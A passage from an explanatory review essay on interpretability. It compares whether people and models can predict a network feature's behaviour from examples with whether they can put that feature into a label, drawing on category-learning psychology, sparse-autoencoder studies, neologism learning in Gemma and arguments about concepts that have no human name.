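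In a second test, the models judged whether sentences fitted an invented grammar. In many runs, o3-mini wrote that it couldn't find a general rule and had compared each sentence with those it had read. That fits its answers, since it rejected nearly every new sentence, including grammatical ones. In effect, it acted as an exemplar-conditioned simulator that accepted only exact matches.

Other studies find a looser connection between what models do and what they can explain. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tested rule learning in text games. Across 48 combinations of model and task, the models that stated the rules better also tended to play better, with a rank correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.85 for people. Some models may have succeeded by retrieving examples they had seen, without using a rule. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models explained their own answers, and other models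 used the explanations to predict what the first models would do next. The best models' explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions, so they contained some information about how those models decide.

Asking for a rule can also change how well the observer predicts. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026), models classifying images from a few examples were 93.8% accurate when they only had to classify, and 90.1% accurate when they also had to give the most formal kind of explanation. The request for a rule should therefore come in a separate run, after the predictions.

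If the observer can't state a rule, someone else may be able to. A strong writer could read several hundred of the observer's predictions, as GPT-4o read the tutors' replies, and write a label for them. If the label then predicts the observer's answers on new items, it describes the pattern that the observer couldn't put into words.

### Categories that people learn but can't describe

Psychologists have found the same problem in people. In a typical experiment, participants sort pictures into two categories by trial and error. *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) used rectangles of green dots that varied in size and dot density. For some participants only size mattered, so "the big ones are B" was a complete label. For others the boundary ran diagonally, so the category depended on size and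 density together. Psychologists call this an information-integration task.

According to an influential theory, COVIS (Competition between Verbal and Implicit Systems), people learn these two kinds of category with different systems. An explicit system holds rules in working memory and tests them, and people can put these rules into words. An implicit system gradually links what a person sees to a response, and it needs immediate feedback. Delaying feedback should therefore hurt only the implicit system. Edmunds and colleagues tested this in their first experiment by giving feedback either after every answer or after every six. The delay lowered accuracy at the end of training from 82% to 71% with the diagonal boundary, but hardly changed it with the size rule (85% and 84%).

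Critics of COVIS argue that the diagonal task is harder because it depends on two properties instead of one. Le Pelley, Newell and Nosofsky tried a two-part rule that people can state, such as "large and dense". Delayed feedback hurt learning of this rule as much as it hurt the diagonal task, as we would expect if people used a single learning system. Edmunds and colleagues reproduced both sets of results, but with the dotted rectangles, delay hurt the diagonal task more than the two-part rule. They conclude that neither account easily explains the findings. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* offers another explanation, in which one neural network learns partly from its current input and partly by changing its connections. The network's behaviour differs across conditions in ways that others had attributed to separate systems.

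Whether people learn the diagonal categories without a rule they could state matters more here than how many learning systems they have. Many probably use a rough rule. If the categories follow the distributions that Edmunds and colleagues published, a rule based on size alone sorts about 77% of the rectangles correctly. For a similar set of categories, *A neurocomputational theory of how explicit learning bootstraps early procedural learning* gives 78.5% as the highest accuracy its explicit system can reach. The people in the experiment averaged 82% after Edmunds and colleagues removed those who had failed to learn, so most of their success can be explained without knowledge they couldn't put into words.

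*Stable, flexible, common, and distinct behaviors support rule-based and information-integration category learning* fitted models of several strategies to people's answers about categories of sounds. Most people used simple rules about one or two dimensions, even when combining the dimensions would have been best. In *The Effect of Concurrent Auditory Working Memory Task in Auditory Category Learning*, at least 32% of learners combined the dimensions in the ordinary version of an information-integration task, but none did while also doing a memory task. This is hard to reconcile with COVIS, a theory of category learning which predicts that a memory load should interfere with using rules but not with the implicit system that combines the dimensions.

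A gap between examples and a label could arise in the same way if the observer is following a rough rule that anyone could state and the label writer chose a different one. *A Single Paradigm for Implicit and Statistical Learning* uses a method that could help check this. After each answer about an artificial language, 22 students pressed a key to say whether they had guessed, followed an intuition they couldn't explain, remembered particular sequences, or applied a rule. Observers of features could do the same. High accuracy on answers they attributed to intuition would support the premise that they had no rule to state, while high accuracy on answers they attributed to memory would suggest that they were comparing new cases with remembered examples. The method relies on people's reports, though, and some may call a rule an intuition because they have never tried to put it into words.

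### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues come closest to testing recognition and naming on the same features. They trained sparse autoencoders on six image models: two trained on labelled photographs (ViT-S and ViT-B) and four general-purpose "foundation" models. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic picture and nine photographs that strongly activate it, along with heat maps of where it fired. Some then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to fire, while others wrote a short description of the feature. The analysis covers 377 people.

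A click scored 50 if it landed on a point of average activation and 100 if it landed on the peak. The image-and-text model CLIP scored descriptions for plausibility, meaning how well the words matched the activating parts of the nine photographs. A language model scored them for agreement, meaning how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

| Image model | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement |
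|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |

When people could locate a model's features more accurately, they could generally describe them better too. Click scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the plausibility of the descriptions and 0.82 with their agreement, though these correlations rest on only six models. However, although people located CLIP's features about as well as ViT-S's and much better than SigLIP's, their descriptions of CLIP's features agreed no better than their descriptions of SigLIP's.

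Colin and colleagues show examples of individual features that people located accurately or inaccurately and described well or badly, in all four combinations. The features that people located accurately but described badly are the natural candidates for ones they recognise but can't name. Nobody knows how common these are, because the published analysis doesn't report a count or a correlation across individual features.

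A poor description score is also weak evidence that a description was impossible, because participants wrote one short sentence and couldn't test or revise it. CLIP checks whether the words suit the photographs, not whether a reader could use them to predict where the feature fires. A person might also click accurately just by choosing the most prominent object. The missing step is to give one participant's description to another, who would click on the same new photographs without seeing any examples. The difference between the two sets of clicks would be an example-label gap.

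People's confidence in a feature's name does not reliably show whether the name is right. Participants were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, but they were worst at locating those features.

### Teaching a concept without describing it

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for chess concepts that people might not have yet. They developed a method for extracting these concepts from AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without learning from human games. They taught each concept through positions that illustrate it instead of a description. Four top grandmasters got better at solving such positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero has some knowledge that chess players lacked but can learn.

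The four grandmasters, among the best human observers available, learned from examples concepts that had no established vocabulary. But four players is a small sample, and none of them was taught in words for comparison. A grandmaster who has learned a concept from chess positions might also be able to explain it to another grandmaster. If so, the concept had no name only because no one had understood it yet.

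In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could describe in words what it had learned from examples, but they measured the model's replies instead of a feature's activations.

1. They added one new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B and left everything else in the model unchanged.
2. They adjusted the numbers that represent the word, using 2,100 examples. In each, a request ended by asking for an answer of the kind the new word names, and the reply had some property, such as being flattering or only one sentence long.
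3. They asked Gemma a series of questions about what the word meant, and a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed its answers into a definition.
4. They put the definition in place of the word and checked whether Gemma's replies still had the property.

The score measures how far the word or definition moves Gemma from its ordinary replies toward the example replies, as a percentage of the full distance. Gemma's ordinary replies averaged about 43 sentences and the one-sentence examples about 1, so an instruction that brought the average down to 22 would score 50%.

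Across seven properties, the new words scored 92% on average, the definitions 83%, and the best one-word synonym that Gemma offered 39%. The new words' 9-point lead over the definitions comes from a single property, frequent use of the word "like", for which the new word scored 103% and the definition 32%. Without that property, the definitions average 92% and the new words 90%. Frequent use of "like" is easy to describe, so the gap reflects a bad definition rather than a property that is hard to put into words. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that even the 32% came from Gemini noticing the many uses of "like" in Gemma's answers, not from Gemma describing the habit.

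So the definitions did well whenever they picked out the right property. But the researchers had chosen simple properties by name, so the experiment couldn't have turned up one without a name. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of the work, Hewitt writes that nobody has yet worked out when models can describe what they have learned in this way, and asks whether they do it less well when the property is less tied to particular words.

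### Does a feature need a name?

Paulo and Belrose hold that a feature is interpretable if people can intuitively tell its activating examples from others, even if nobody can put the difference into words. Under this definition, mistakes in writing or reading labels don't affect the score. The definition also matches how people treat many of their own abilities, such as recognising a friend's voice without being able to describe it.

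On this view, features that observers predict from examples alone count as successes. But the definition leaves out everything a label is useful for besides prediction. It is also open to the similarity objection, because it would treat observers as understanding a feature even if they only told passages apart by a superficial resemblance.

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, worry about features for which people have no concept at all. They call these xeno-representations, and their first argument counts possibilities. Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the set of internal states that a network can be in at some point in its computation. A property is any way of dividing the states into those that have it and those that don't, so there is one property for every subset of $\mathcal{Z}$. A description is a finite string of symbols, and all such strings can be arranged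 in one endless list. If $\mathcal{Z}$ is infinite, its subsets cannot be listed that way, by a theorem of Georg Cantor's. Writing $\mathcal{D}$ for the properties that some description picks out and $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Z})$ for all properties,

$$|\mathcal{D}| \le |\mathbb{N}| < |\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Z})|.$$

Some properties therefore have no description, in words, mathematics or computer code.

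Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states, $N$, and $2^N$ properties. Listing every state that has a property would describe it, but the list would usually be far too long to use. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives about $10^{141}$ strings of 30 words, but a system with just 500 states has about $10^{150}$ properties, so most of them can't have a 30-word label of their own.

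The count is weak evidence about actual features. As Pierucci and colleagues point out, nearly all of those properties are arbitrary groupings that a network has no use for. Every feature that a researcher can study also has an exact finite description, which is the formula and the weights that compute it. A feature may still lack a description that a person can understand, but counting can't show whether training produces such features. Pierucci and colleagues expect training on human writing to give models many human categories, but they say that whether trained models contain anything beyond those categories is an empirical question. The xeno-representations they describe are all hypothetical.

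One hypothetical example is a feature that fires on a deceptive promise in a conversation, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule reads, and a late branch that changes a computer program's result. "An expectation that turns out wrong" roughly fits all four, but the feature might respond to something narrower. Someone who had seen enough examples might learn to predict when the feature fires without being able to describe it any better.

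Pierucci and colleagues' stronger argument is that researchers' search methods favour concepts people already have. Most methods start from one of these, such as refusal or truthfulness, and look for it inside the model. Methods that start without a concept usually still judge what they find by whether it gets a sensible label. Finding familiar concepts this way is therefore no evidence that a model contains only familiar ones. They propose looking instead for internal structures that researchers can locate repeatedly and that change the model's behaviour when altered, but whose labels stay poor or keep changing.

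The two positions differ most over features that observers can predict neither from examples nor from a label. Under Paulo and Belrose's test, these features are uninterpretable. But some could be what Pierucci and colleagues are looking for, because people may be unable to learn a distinction foreign to human concepts even from examples. Prediction can't separate such a feature from a jumble, so researchers would have to change the feature inside the network and see whether the effects are consistent.

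### Nameless in which language, at what length, and to whom

Languages divide the world differently, so a feature can have a name in one language but not in another. Pierucci and colleagues give the example of Russian, which has separate basic words for lighter blue (*goluboy*) and darker blue (*siniy*). A feature that fires only on lighter blue can be labelled with one word in Russian but needs two in English. English and Korean also break up descriptions of movement differently, and people find smells much easier to name in some languages than in others.

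The English speaker's two words also show why label length matters. Many features cannot be labelled in one word, but most of these could be labelled in a paragraph. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, full definitions scored about twice as high as the best synonyms. A claim that a feature is nameless therefore also needs to specify a maximum label length.

Whether a written label is useful may depend most on who is reading it. In Edmunds and colleagues' diagonal task, a rectangle almost always belongs to category A if its density is higher than its size, with both measured on the experimenters' scale from 0 to 100. This rule is a complete label for a reader who has the measurements, but it is nearly useless to someone looking at the rectangles, because people have no common unit for size and density.

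Some labels may be meaningful to models but not to people. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word that made it give one-sentence answers, and it suggested "lack", among others. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its replies from about 43 sentences to 16 on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never seen the new word, went from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt reports that asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same terse tone, so "lack" is in some ways the better description for these models, though a person reading it as a label wouldn't know what to expect.

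People can also make up a name, as they did with "doomscrolling". But a new word means nothing to a reader until someone defines it or shows what it applies to. If nobody can define it, the reader has to learn it from the same examples that an exemplar-conditioned simulator would see. A reader who hadn't seen those examples and was given only the word as a label would predict the feature's activations no better than chance.
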